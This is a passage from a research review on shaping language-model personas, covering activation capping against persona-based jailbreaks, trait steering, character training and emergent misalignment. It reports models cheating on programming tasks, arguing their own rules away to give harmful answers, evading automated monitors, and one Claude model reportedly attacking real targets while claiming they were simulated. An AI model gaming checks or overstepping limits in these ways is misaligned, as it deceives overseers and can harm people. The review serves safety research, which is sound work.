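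### Holding a model near its default persona

Lu and colleagues tried to keep a model in its default assistant persona rather than give it a better one. They averaged the activations behind the default assistant's answers, then subtracted the average for all the roles the model had fully adopted. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In the middle layers, it is close to the main direction along which the 275 roles differ (a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 in all three models).

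To test whether distance from the default predicts harm, researchers paired each role with 10 harmless opening questions. They recorded where the model's first answer fell on the axis, then followed each of these 2,750 openings with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave harmful replies, and answers near that end very rarely led to any. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often harmful replies occurred. Much of the rest depends on the role. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

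Where a reply falls on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. A model that has left the assistant's range can therefore return to it. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and answered unethical questions. After several ordinary how-to questions, it had returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

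The intervention is called activation capping. At each step, software measures how far the activation $h$ lies along the axis $v$ and applies

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 7 stays as it is, because the minimum is 0. For an activation at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and brings the activation up to 5. Ordinary steering pushes every activation, whereas capping touches only those that have strayed. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at roughly the default assistant's own average position and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80.

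Capping cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Those jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so after a cut of that size, roughly 26% to 35% of attempts would still succeed. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so results on new attacks may be somewhat worse.

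In one case study, a simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model encouraged it. With capping, Llama treated the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping still allowed some role-play. Capped Qwen played the broker but steered the user toward legal alternatives.

The method assumes that the default persona is the safe one and that harm comes from moving away from it along this axis. The first assumption is doubtful for sycophancy, since the default assistant is often sycophantic. The second fails for Zhong and Li's "compliant" persona, whose direction hardly overlaps with the axis. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier or reasoning models, and applying a cap requires access to a model's internals.

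### How precisely can developers set a trait?

Developers who want a model to be somewhat more careful, but not extreme, need fine control. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) comes closest to offering it for the Big Five. Its system converts five scores from 0 to 100 into 64 learned vectors and places them before the conversation, where a written persona would go. The vectors are trained on dialogues by people or characters with known traits, and on two personality questionnaires that the model must answer as the target person would. A second stage trains the model to prefer replies that both sound natural and fit the profile.

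On two questionnaires not used in training, the typical error was between 8.9 and 12.4 points, and higher targets almost always gave higher scores. This is impressive control over self-reports, which Cho and colleagues trained directly, but control over conversation is less exact. In another test, two agents with random profiles talked for ten turns, and people judged which showed more of a trait.

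| Method, on Llama 3 8B | People identified the right agent | Naturalness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores written in the prompt | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Activation steering | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| FATE-5 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Perfect accuracy isn't realistic, because if the scores were spread evenly, about a fifth of random pairs would have targets within 10 points of each other. Even so, FATE-5 beat a simple prompt by only about 5 points, and steering achieved the same gain but made the dialogue very unnatural. The study didn't measure safety, so we don't know whether moving agreeableness from 60 to 70 would reliably change conduct.

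A second problem is that steering one trait tends to move the others. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered two models up and down on each Big Five trait, and GPT-4o-mini rated all five traits in the replies from 1 to 5. They repeated the test with steering vectors altered so that no two overlapped. The table shows the difference in ratings between upward and downward steering in Llama 3 8B.

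| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait | The same two changes with non-overlapping vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | Neuroticism, −3.5 | 2.9 and −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | Neuroticism, −2.9 | 2.9 and 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | Neuroticism, −3.1 | 3.0 and −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | Conscientiousness, 2.8 | 3.7 and −3.1 (neuroticism) |
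| Neuroticism | 3.1 | Agreeableness, −3.1 | 3.2 and −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering toward openness reduced neuroticism more than it increased openness. Removing the overlap between traits hardly helped and made the text less fluent. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the model moves along a broader social dimension. Some of the effect could come from the judge, which may rate any pleasant reply as open, agreeable and calm. *PERSONA* (2026), however, reports that its trait vectors had independent effects in controlled tests, so it isn't settled whether traits can be changed separately. This matters for safety because the "Calm Authority" persona was dangerous although its component traits were fairly safe. A developer who raises one trait may create an untested combination.

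### Warm training with disagreeable users

The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports that warm training can weaken resistance to jailbreaks. As a remedy, it proposes changing only the training conversations. GPT-4o gives the user a disagreeable persona by rewriting their messages to be skeptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, then rewrites the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. The model learns from these conversations to stay kind without giving in.

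The idea came from a pilot in which the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of conversations, one for each end of each Big Five trait. Training on the low-agreeableness set gave the lowest jailbreak rate. The main experiment used about 3,000 rewritten conversations and four models. The table shows how many of 300 harmful instructions each model failed to refuse.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
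|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.0% | 95.7% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| Warm replies only | 51.7% | 56.3% | 49.0% | 36.0% |
| Disagreeable users, original replies | 18.0% | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| Disagreeable users, warm and calming replies | 42.3% | 27.7% | 41.3% | 26.7% |

The full method had a lower jailbreak rate than ordinary warm training in all four models, but SmolLM3 and Qwen still had slightly higher rates than before any training. The method is meant to fix a safety loss caused by warm training, but ordinary warm training made only two of the models less safe and made the other two safer. On a second set of 265 attacks, Qwen gave harmful replies 37.7% of the time with the full method, compared with 32.1% with ordinary warm training.

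Changing only the users' messages gave three of the four models their best resistance to jailbreaks. The paper argues that the calming replies are still necessary because the models gained little or no warmth without them. But SmolLM3 gained exactly as much warmth from the disagreeable users alone as it did with the calming replies, and its jailbreak rate was less than half as high.

The comparison with ordinary warm training isn't quite fair, either. Only the prompt for the calming replies instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement. The version with original replies avoids this problem and supports the claim about disagreeable users. But the experiment had no group trained on the unaltered conversations, so the original replies might account for some of the effect.

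MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The jailbreak count relied on refusal phrases, which can't distinguish a good refusal from an unhelpful reply. In one sample conversation about a security tool, the trained model never supplied the harmful script, but it opened all five replies with the same sentence.

### Character training

Leading laboratories try to build a good persona into the model from the start, a practice known as character training. According to Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, Anthropic uses it to encourage traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and OpenAI trains its models to match a published list of desired behavior, the Model Spec. Anthropic's equivalent is a document it calls a constitution. Neither company discloses its full method, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version in three steps:

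1. They write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A larger model reads the statements and answers questions in character, while the model in training answers without them. Preference training then teaches it to favor the in-character answers.
3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself, and then learns from this text.

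Researchers used prompting, steering or training to give three small models 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that puts humanity's flourishing first. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the reply. Prompted personas often disappeared, and the models went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas lasted best on average.

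The third step made a clear difference in another test. The researchers let the original model write the first reply in a conversation, then had the trained model continue. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, the classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 for fully trained models and 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the self-written text.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no damage to general ability, except in a deliberately malicious persona. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. The flourishing persona is supposed to tell hard truths, so its lower score is awkward, though the same persona slightly raised Gemma's score.

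The classifier recognized a style of speaking, so the results show that a trained style is hard to dislodge, but not that a model with a loving persona would refuse to leak patients' data. The same method also trained a malicious persona, which hides harm in helpful-looking advice, so character training makes bad personas last as well as good ones.

### When training brings out a villain

Developers can also give a model a lasting bad character by accident. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with deliberate security flaws, it began to give malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, using a tool that separates them into individual features. Several features for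 misaligned characters had grown stronger. The most influential one, a "toxic persona" feature, could predict whether a model would misbehave broadly.

In this account, a malicious or careless character would write flawed code, so training on such code shifts the assistant toward that kind of character. In these experiments, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and weakening one in a misaligned model brought it nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on the stories didn't reliably cause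 misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from them did, which suggests that training a model to answer as a villain does more harm than training it on text about villains.

Some results don't fit the idea that training on narrow bad data simply switches a model's character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of such data, including risky financial advice. Some of the models that then behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others described themselves as aligned. Asking a model about its character would miss the second group. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, moving the assistant back toward a good character might not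 undo all the damage.

These experiments offer some support for the hope behind character training. If teaching a model a narrow bad habit can make its whole character bad, then teaching it good conduct in some situations might lead to good conduct in others. The experiments also show that training can easily replace the character a developer wanted.

### Does a good character survive pressure?

The evidence on whether the effect lasts is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later training. It also cites a study in which models trained toward beneficial traits resisted harmful fine-tuning better than comparison models. But OpenAI researchers found that some effects of such early training disappeared when they later trained the model for capability,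 and another group erased them with a small share of conflicting data.

Khursheed and colleagues then tested a harder case, in which later training rewards behavior that the character forbids. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution whose five rules include avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Next, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. The table shows how often the model gave seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind.

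| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No character training | 82% | About the same as the row below |
| Character training | 60% | About the same as the row above |
| Character training, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | Lower than without that reward | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but didn't stop it. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so that rule didn't cause the delay. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards didn't restore their refusals.

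The trained character did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for models without character training. One argued that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The character-trained models had kept their rules but learned to find reasons not to apply them. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training may have contributed to real incidents, such as one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

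Character training kept some of its effect outside the rewarded behavior. After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the character-trained models cheated on new programming tasks too, but on unrelated text tasks they cheated about half as often as the model without character training. After the training on harmful math problems, they lied barely more than before on the MASK honesty test.

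The experiment used one moderately sized model and rewarded bad behavior much more directly than a developer normally would by mistake. Its results for monitoring are mixed. By watching for reasoning that argues a rule away, a developer could catch a model that is learning to break it. But after training on programming tasks, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats on one of the two benchmarks, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.
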